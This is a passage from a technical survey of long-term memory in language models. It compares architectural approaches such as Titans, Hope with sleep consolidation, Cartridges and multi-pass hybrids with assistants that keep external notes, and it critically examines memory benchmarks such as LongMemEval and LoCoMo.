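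Removing the forgetting term raised the memory's perplexity from 27.0 to 29.0, and removing momentum did almost as much harm. On BABILong, which requires combining facts scattered through very long documents, a small Titans model outscored GPT-4. It also beat a Llama model that had document search and about 70 times as many parameters. However, the researchers had fine-tuned Titans, but not GPT-4, for this benchmark. A later paper from the same group says small models of this kind do much worse on BABILong without fine-tuning.

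The Titans researchers didn't publish their code with the paper, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, wrote their own version, guessing at several details. Their results support the memory more than the design as a whole. In a film recommendation task, adding the memory raised the main score from 0.34 to 0.44, but an ordinary transformer, BERT4Rec, scored 0.45. They blame splitting the input into short segments, which lowered the score about as much as the memory raised it. In a test of filling in missing words, Titans and the ordinary model were nearly level, but both were right less than 6% of the time, so this test is weak evidence about a well-trained language model.

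Di Nepi and colleagues also froze the transformer after training and let only the memory keep changing as it processed news articles. The memory learned nothing useful. After 50 passes, its scores had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and with more passes they slowly got worse. One explanation they offer is that the frozen matrices keep producing the same kinds of keys and values while the memory drifts away from them. Their model was very weak, and the original paper never claimed that repeated passes would help, but this was a more direct test of lasting learning than any in that paper.

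### Hope: feed-forward blocks with different speeds

Titans has one part that changes with every token and others that never change in use. In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz and colleagues fill in the range between them. Their design, Hope, combines a new version of Titans, which also learns how to change its own update rule, with a chain of feed-forward blocks:

y = Fₙ( … F₂(F₁(x)) … )

Each block Fᵢ has a chunk length Cᵢ, and its weights change only at the end of each chunk:

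new weights = old weights − (sum of η × gradient over the last Cᵢ tokens)

Suppose three blocks have chunk lengths of 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. Over 10,000 tokens, the first block changes ten times, the second twice and the third once. A block's frequency is the number of times it changes for each change in the slowest block, so the frequencies are 10, 2 and 1. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one block that never changes after training.

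The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, while the slow ones change less often and keep it longer. If a fast block loses something a slower one still has, the network may be able to recover part of it. This view of memory differs from that of *Titans*, which argued for distinct modules with separate jobs.

Updating the blocks at different speeds can delay forgetting but not prevent it. In the example, all three blocks change at token 10,000, so information can disappear from all of them in the same step. Each block also has a fixed number of weights, so new knowledge must eventually compete with old knowledge for space.

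### Sleep: copying before overwriting

*Language Models Need Sleep*, by Behrouz and colleagues, adds a step that copies information into a slower block before a faster one changes. The model receives no new text during this step, so the researchers compare it to sleep. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 account of the work, presents it as a way for models to keep learning new facts after release.

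Suppose that a fast block has stored the fact that Ana comes from Porto and is about to change. The copying takes three steps:

1. **Calculate the change.** The system works out the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. **Copy the old knowledge.** It activates a small set of unused weights in the next slower block. The current model then acts as a teacher. The student is the same model with the fast block already changed and the extra weights switched on. Training adjusts only the extra weights, until the student's predictions match the teacher's. If the teacher says Porto, the student should learn to say it too.
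3. **Apply the change.** The fast block takes on its new weights, and the system clears any extra weights that the fast block had received during earlier sleep, so that it can use them again.

The model generates the training text itself, partly as the teacher and partly as the student, so the system doesn't need to keep Ana's original message. But it may fail to copy a fact that never comes up in the generated text. Rewarding the student for continuing the teacher's texts in a similar way helps it use what it has copied.

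The extra weights protect older knowledge in the slow block because nothing else in that block changes during the copying. Capacity is still limited, though, because the slowest block has no slower one to pass its knowledge to. Its extra weights will run out unless developers keep adding more or the block overwrites old ones. In practice, the researchers build in all the extra weights from the start and switch them on when needed.

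A second stage, called dreaming, adapts SEAL, which trains a model to write its own study material. As the model writes about new information, dreaming also switches on a randomly chosen expert at each step to encourage unexpected connections. It then keeps the texts whose gradients suggest they would teach the model most, along with a few random ones.

### New facts and old skills

The researchers repeated the SEAL experiment, in which a model has to answer questions about Wikipedia passages without seeing them again:

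| Method | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the passages | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on the passages alone | 33.4% | 32.0% |
| SEAL | 46.7% | 43.2% |
| Sleep, two memory levels | 48.1% | 44.3% |
| Sleep, four memory levels | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7% | 36.2% |

The SEAL scores are close to those in the original SEAL paper, so the comparison looks fair. Sleep scored higher than SEAL, but its lead with 200 passages was about 29 of 974 questions. Most of the benefit comes from dreaming, since without it sleep was only 2 to 4 points better than fine-tuning on the bare passages. Well-chosen training text therefore accounts for most of the improvement here, as it did for ordinary transformers.

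On a set of abstract puzzles, sleep succeeded 80% of the time and SEAL 72.5%. There were eight test puzzles with five attempts at each, so the difference is three attempts out of 40.

The main test of forgetting used Kalamang and Manchu, two languages the models hadn't learned in their original training. The models translated each language into English after studying it alone or studying both in turn. After studying both, a model relying only on its context window lost most of what it had gained. Models with sleep kept much more, and each additional stage of copying helped. With three stages, the model did nearly as well as when it had studied each language alone. Ordinary fine-tuning did so badly on at least one language that its result fell outside the paper's graph.

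Sleep also did best in tests where a model had to learn new categories of text in stages without losing the old ones. In one test, the categories were 77 kinds of customer request to a bank. The researchers ran these tests on Llama models with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, to which they added the new blocks. The other methods tested included one that protects weights important to earlier tasks, and Hope without the copying step.

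These results are better evidence of lasting memory than anything in *Titans*, but the experiment with 200 passages trained the model on all of them together, so it doesn't show whether the model still remembers the first passage after learning the last. *SEAL* also tested training on passages one after another, and found that the model's recall of earlier passages got worse as it learned new ones.

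It is also unclear how much the extra weights matter. On competition mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model that used sleep without them scored only about one point lower on each of three tests. The same comparison on the two languages would show whether the added capacity is what prevents forgetting.

### Cartridges: a trained cache for each collection

Another way to keep a text is to train a small replacement for its key-value cache. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, an ordinary cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 84 gigabytes. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) instead train a much shorter list of keys and values while keeping the model's weights frozen. A program can save the result, which they call a cartridge, and load it whenever someone asks about the same documents.

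Training the cartridge to predict the documents word for word gave a perfect copy in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model could do little with it except recite. Much like this, a model in the biography experiments that had read one wording of each fact could continue the text but not answer questions. Eyuboglu and colleagues solved the problem with a method called self-study. The model reads part of the collection and writes both sides of question-and-answer conversations about it. Training then adjusts the cartridge until the model's predictions on these conversations match those it makes with the text in its context window.

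On collections of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens, the cartridges matched ordinary use of the context window on average, while using 38.6 times less memory. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also translated from Kalamang using a cartridge that covered a 484,000-token textbook, which was far too long for the model's context window. The translations were better than those it made with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in context.

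In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz and colleagues report that sleep did better than cartridges on three tests of long documents: questions about patient records, questions about research papers, and a search for one of several hidden items. In the two-language test, cartridges showed severe forgetting in at least one language.

The language result may be unfair to cartridges, because a developer could train a separate one for each language, and training the second would leave the first unchanged. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that a model can use several cartridges together without further training. The sleep paper also says the method uses an auxiliary model to compress the cache, but Eyuboglu and colleagues do not do it that way, so it is hard to tell exactly what the comparison tested.

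Cartridges suit documents that many people consult and that rarely change. They are less convenient for a stream of small facts, because each new collection needs its own training. A cartridge also has no separate entry for each fact, so correcting one probably means retraining the cartridge.

### Thinking before the text disappears

A second group uses the word sleep for something different. Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, work with hybrid models, which combine attention with layers that keep a matrix of fixed size instead of a growing cache. In a simple version, each token changes the matrix S according to

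Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

where α controls forgetting and β the strength of the new entry. The researchers call S fast weights, the term that Schmidhuber's 1992 work made familiar. When the context window is full, the model makes N passes over the text in it, updating S each time, and then clears the cache. It uses a rule learned in training, so it needs no gradients while in use.

Their experiments show that storing information isn't always enough. They gave a four-layer model four strings of 24 ones and zeros, and cleared the cache after each string. The model then had to state the first digit of the result of applying Rule 110, a fixed rule for turning one string into the next, to each string for some number of steps, without any further working. The amount to store was the same however many steps there were, yet an ordinary hybrid model quickly got worse as the number rose. It had room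 for the strings, but one pass didn't give it enough computation to work out the answers before the cache was cleared.

More passes helped, most of all on problems that needed many steps. They also helped on a task that required following a chain of links between items, and on maths word problems with models already trained in the ordinary way. The string puzzle is a favourable case because the task specifies in advance which digit the model must give, so the model can compute the answer early. In a real conversation, it would have to prepare for questions it can't predict.

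*Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) applied the idea to plain transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters. These models keep the whole text in context. After each block of tokens, they make extra passes over the block to improve its saved keys and values. A learned gate controls how much of each old vector they keep.

On a long passage of unfamiliar code, a model that processed each block twice matched an ordinary model's predictions with 2.10 times fewer tokens of context, and one that used four passes needed 2.39 times fewer. Generating text from a context of 128,000 tokens took less than 3% longer with one extra pass and 8% longer with three. Training with N passes took about N times as much computation, though, and the comparison matched the models on the amount of text, not computation. The models with extra passes also did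 slightly worse in the first block, where they had to rely on what was already in their weights. The method helps a model use its context better, but it doesn't move anything into longer-term storage.

### What a compressed memory loses

Full attention gives the model access to every token in the context window, including any that seemed unimportant at first. A fixed-size memory can hold only some of that information, which must be selected before it is clear what a later question will require. Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, considers this the main reason compressed memories have done worse than full context on general language tasks.

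Badger argues that next-token training makes the problem worse. Predicting the next word usually requires only a few of the earlier ones, so training does little to make a model retain the rest. To measure how much a model retains, he froze it and trained a second network to reconstruct a 512-token text from the model's vector at the last token. The second network recovered 5.0% of the tokens when the model was a small transformer trained to predict the next token, 4.7% when the transformer was untrained, and 33.5% when it had been trained to reproduce its input. He found that much larger language models also retained little.

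Longer texts were also harder to recover. A transformer trained together with the reconstruction network recovered 95.4% of a 256-token text but only 43.3% of a 512-token one.

Badger tested single vectors, which can hold much less than the weights of a Titans memory. Titans also trains its memory directly to return stored values, which is closer to the training he recommends. His figures therefore don't apply to Titans, but its memory also has a limited capacity. This limit is easiest to see in a memory that consists of a single d × d matrix. Once the matrix gives the right outputs for d linearly independent keys, those outputs determine its output for every other key. Storing an unrelated value for one more key must change the output for at least one of the old keys. A deeper network like the one in Titans doesn't have this exact limit, but it still has only a finite number of possible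 settings.

Titans does well at finding one hidden item partly because it can discard most of the surrounding text and still succeed. Copying out a long list, or answering questions about any detail in a contract, is much harder. Eyuboglu and colleagues say that designs like Titans don't match attention on tasks that depend heavily on recall.

As a remedy, Badger proposes training models both to predict the next token and to reproduce their input. In one version, he trains a network to store text accurately, then freezes it. A second network learns to read the stored memories and then to predict from them. This should make better use of the available space, but a fixed space still can't hold unlimited text.

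### A long text or a later session

Carrying information from the start of a long text to its end is a different task from keeping a fact for next week. The tests of these designs often measure only the first:

| Design | What the tests measured | Did they test a fact after its text had gone? |
|---|---|---|
| Titans | Finding and combining facts in one long text | No |
| Hope with sleep | Long texts, new facts and new languages | Yes, through changed weights |
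| Cartridges | Questions about a collection of documents | Yes, through a saved file |
| Hybrid models with extra passes | Questions after clearing the cache | Only within the same sequence, since the fast weights start from zero each time |
| Transformers with extra passes | Predictions later in the same text | No |

A program could save the Titans memory when a session ends and load it for the next one, but the forgetting term might then erase most of it. If α averaged 0.001, a stored change would shrink by half about every 700 tokens unless something renewed it. For half of it to survive a million tokens, α would have to average less than one in a million. The network can produce values that small, but it learned to set α on texts of 4,000 tokens, where such small values would have had little benefit.

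For privacy, a service would also need a separate memory for each user. The same applies to sleep when the new information is private. The extra weights that sleep adds are a small part of the model, so storing a set for each user may be practical, but the service would also have to run the copying and dreaming for each user.

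## Assistants that keep notes: memory without a new architecture

A service can store text about each user instead of separate weights. A program saves notes outside the model and later pastes the relevant ones into the context window. This leaves the network unchanged, whereas kNN-LM and RETRO build the lookup into the prediction step. ChatGPT and Claude both use saved text for user memory.

### From a remark to a later reply

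A user might mention in March that their colleague Ana comes from Porto, then ask in June for help with a speech for her leaving party. To use that detail in the speech, the assistant has to save it in March, then find it and put it in the prompt in June.

Claude saves notes by topic during the conversation, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. It chooses what to keep, though the user can also tell it to remember something. By default it leaves out sensitive subjects such as health and religion, and it won't save government ID numbers or criminal history even if the user asks.

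ChatGPT's first memory feature, launched in April 2024, relied on strong cues such as "remember". OpenAI's *Dreaming* acknowledged in June 2026 that the notes missed anything without such a cue and tended to become outdated. A background process now reviews past chats and rewrites the notes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that they went. OpenAI calls this dreaming, but unlike the dreaming in *Language Models Need Sleep*, it doesn't train the model's weights.

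ChatGPT and Claude can use old chats without rereading all of them. ChatGPT looks for past context only "when it is likely to improve a response", according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude can search old chats by retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the request and adds them to the prompt. The search appears as a step in the conversation.

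Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps its notes as plain text files on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes an index file with one line per note. Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the index, whichever comes first, into the context window at the start of every session. The notes themselves stay on disk until Claude opens them. Users can also write a file of standing instructions, which the program loads in full.

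Once the note about Ana is in the context window, the model processes it like any other text. It can therefore answer "Which of my colleagues comes from Porto?" as easily as "Where does Ana come from?" A model trained on the same sentence often can't answer the first question.

If a note is wrong, the user can edit it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a company that has changed its name. The user corrects one file, and later conversations use the new name. An edit to the model's weights would have to work for every wording of a question about the name.

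Deleting a fact takes more care, because it may be in several places. In both assistants, deleting a chat can leave behind a note made from it. To remove a saved memory from ChatGPT completely, the user has to delete the note, the original chat and any other source, such as a file or a connected email. The summary ChatGPT shows users omits some of what the assistant can draw on, so users can't check everything by reading it. Claude Code's files are easier to check, because the user can open all of them.

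### LongMemEval and LoCoMo

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. Each history has about 115,000 tokens in the smaller version of the test and 1.5 million in the larger. Some questions ask for one detail, while others require combining several sessions, working out dates or using the latest version of a fact that has changed. For 30 questions, the right response is that the user never mentioned the matter. The researchers hid the facts in passing remarks, so a user who has bought a car might only ask about insuring it.

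*Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) traces how two systems handled the question "How many different doctors did I visit?" The answer is three, and the evidence is in three of 45 sessions. The simpler system compared vectors for the question and the sessions, and gave the model the ten closest sessions. None of the three relevant sessions was among them, so the model answered that the user had recorded no doctor visits. A keyword search also missed the three sessions. Chanhnourack's own system searched more widely and gave the model 16 sessions, with the relevant ones in 13th, 15th and 16th place. The model then counted correctly and left out a colonoscopy that the user was only considering.

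In August 2024, ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 58% of a sample of these questions correctly, after only three to six sessions per question. GPT-4o got 92% right when it had the full text of the sessions in its context window. ChatGPT had usually saved the facts but later altered them as it compressed its notes. By 2026, two systems did better on the full set of 500 questions. Chanhnourack's system got 95.8% and 95% right in two runs, and Chronos, from the consultancy PwC, got 95.6%.

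These scores are too close to rank. The language model that grades the test changed three verdicts when it regraded the first run's answers. Chanhnourack also developed his system on the same 500 questions, so it might do worse on new ones.

Two of his other comparisons are more informative. In one, his full system scored 474 and the simpler search scored 454, with nominally the same model reading the results. In the other, he gave the same retrieved text to different models, and their scores ranged from 93 to 479. The set-ups differed in more than the model, but the range suggests that a high score depends at least as much on the model reading the notes as on the system that keeps them.

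LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues released in 2024, has ten conversations of about 16,000 tokens each and 1,986 questions. GPT-4-turbo originally scored 32% and people 88%, while the memory company Mem0 now reports 91.6% for its own system, according to *Beyond Recall* (2026). The test has serious faults:

- An audit by Penfield Labs found that 99 of 1,540 answers in the key were wrong, and that the language model used as a judge accepted 63% of deliberately wrong answers (*Ground Truth First*, 2026). With a strict judge, a system that was always right would score only about 93.6%.
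- Some answers have no basis in the conversation. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) gives the example "Middle-class or wealthy", which is a guess about a speaker's background.
- More than a fifth of the questions are traps with no answer. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) leaves them out because a system gets the point for replying that it has no information, so losing the conversation helps. One widely used scoring script has the opposite fault and marks every such reply wrong, as *ATANT v1.1* (2026) points out.

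A LoCoMo conversation also fills less than 2% of a million-token context window, so a current model can read all of it without a memory system. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that, as context windows grow, scores on such tests increasingly reflect how well the model reasons.

Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives the results of OpenAI's own tests of ChatGPT's memory for 2025 and 2026. Factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8%, following the user's preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%, and "long-term accuracy" from 52.2% to 75.1%. The gains are large, but the new version still fails about one time in six on factual recall and one time in four on long-term accuracy.

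### Acting on a note

Answering a question about an old conversation is easier than using information from it at the right moment. *MemoryArena* (2026) gives agents linked tasks, such as planning and web searches, in which later steps depend on what the agents learned in earlier sessions. Models with nearly perfect LoCoMo scores scored only 40% to 60% on it, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026).

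Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested this with tasks in customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. For example, an agent and a customer agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to issue it in a later one. In the hardest version, the fact changes in between. These are the results for the model GPT-4.1-mini, as ranges across the three kinds of task:

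| What the program keeps | What happens to the old value | Success when a fact has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0% |
| The full history | It stays, in order of date | 95–100% |
| Past sessions, searched by vector | It stays, and may turn up beside the new one | 35–70% |
| A summary, rewritten after each session | The rewriting usually drops it | 70–100% |
| A list of facts | The new value overwrites it | 75–100% |
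| A list of facts and a vector search | The search can bring it back | 50–80% |

Similarity search can't distinguish newer values from older ones, and adding it to the list of facts made the list less reliable. This supports OpenAI's decision to keep rewriting ChatGPT's memory. But rewriting also has a drawback, because it can discard details needed to answer later questions. Wu and colleagues found in 2024 that reducing conversations to separate facts lowered overall accuracy for this reason.

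The agent also sometimes failed to use the right note after finding it. In 55 of the hardest tasks, the vector search retrieved the current value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The automatic count may miss a few cases where the agent wrote the value in a different form. GPT-4.1-mini is also an old, small model, but Mishra and Mishra saw the same pattern in a brief check with Claude Sonnet 5. The failure resembles the interference between sources in earlier experiments, except that here both competing values come from the context.

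### Reading everything instead

If the context window were long enough, a program could skip the notes and give the model the whole history. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash accepts a million tokens, which is enough for eight histories from the smaller version of LongMemEval but too few for a single history from the larger version.

A working agent produces far more text than that. In *LongMemEval-V2*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026) collected records of agents using websites such as an online shop and an office help desk. They wrote 451 questions about what an experienced colleague would have learned there, each accompanied by up to 115 million tokens of records. Without the records, the best model they tried answered 14.1% of the questions correctly.

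They also measured how well models read long records when no search is necessary. They gave GPT-5.4-mini only the records that contained the answer, which average more than 200,000 tokens each, and it was right 65% of the time. When they cut these records down to the relevant moments and added short notes, it was right 86% of the time. Some of the full records were too long for its context window, which explains part of the gap. It is also a small model, and the gap might be smaller for a larger one. But the result suggests that a model can do better with relevant excerpts and short notes than with the full records.

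On the full test, the best method stored the records as files and let a coding agent look through them. It opened files, followed leads and assembled the evidence for a second model to read:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best existing search system | 48.5% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the files | 69.3% |
| Coding agent with added guides and search scripts | 72.5% |

This is probably the best evidence for plain notes, since it needed no change to any model. But it was slow. Codex took about three minutes per question, and the improved version took about a third less time.

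Supplying the full history also costs more. In Mishra and Mishra's customer support tasks, sessions with the full history cost 2.7 times as much as sessions with no memory, while sessions with a list of facts cost 1.4 times as much. Per dollar, the best method for each kind of task brought 2.7 to 3.9 times as much improvement as the full history. Those histories were short, and the difference should grow with longer ones unless the service can reuse earlier computation.

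### Whether notes are enough

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, list "external-memory-first" first among their principles for building real systems. They would keep current and obscure facts in outside documents and general patterns in the weights. They are less confident about long contexts, because text that is "visible" to a model isn't always "usable". Wu and colleagues likewise consider a coding agent with files a strong way to manage memory, but see much room for improvement.

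Behrouz and colleagues disagree. They compare the model's condition to amnesia and argue that a model hasn't learned anything from the past if it only reads about it. Zhoubian and colleagues treat memory as a basic part of a model's architecture, and their survey excludes systems that work through the prompt. This exclusion limits the survey's scope but doesn't imply that such systems fail.

People can read and correct notes, and a new fact is available as soon as a program saves it, with no training. Notes also remain usable after a change of model, whereas the stored vectors of a kNN-LM become useless. Anthropic has an experimental feature for moving memories between Claude and other companies' assistants. The new model may still make better or worse use of the same notes, as the wide range of scores in Chanhnourack's comparison suggests.

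Context space limits how much of its notes an assistant can read at once, but the limit is manageable. Anthropic advises users of Claude Code to keep each instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files use more context and make Claude less likely to follow them. An agent can keep a much larger collection of notes on disk as long as it reads only a little at a time.

Relevant notes are harder to find when the request doesn't hint at them. Suppose a user once mentioned a gluten allergy and now asks for a week of dinner recipes. The request doesn't mention allergies, so a search based on it may not find the old remark. An assistant can avoid this by always keeping the most important facts in the prompt, but then it has to choose them before the question is asked. Compressed memories such as Titans also have to choose what to keep in advance. With notes, the original chat may still be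 there to search if the assistant left something out. In this example, Claude wouldn't have saved the allergy at all unless the user had turned on memory for sensitive topics.

Notes also don't change what the model can do without them. This matters little for Ana's home town, but more for a skill or a large body of knowledge, which the model has to work through again each time. When Codex had the right files in *LongMemEval-V2*, it answered 98.6% of questions about fixed details, such as the layout of a page, but only 51.7% of those about recurring pitfalls. The pitfall questions came with a screenshot and a colleague's message, so they may just be harder. The EntiGraph experiment gives more direct evidence that knowledge in the weights helps, since a Llama model that could already search the documents did slightly better after training on text based on them.
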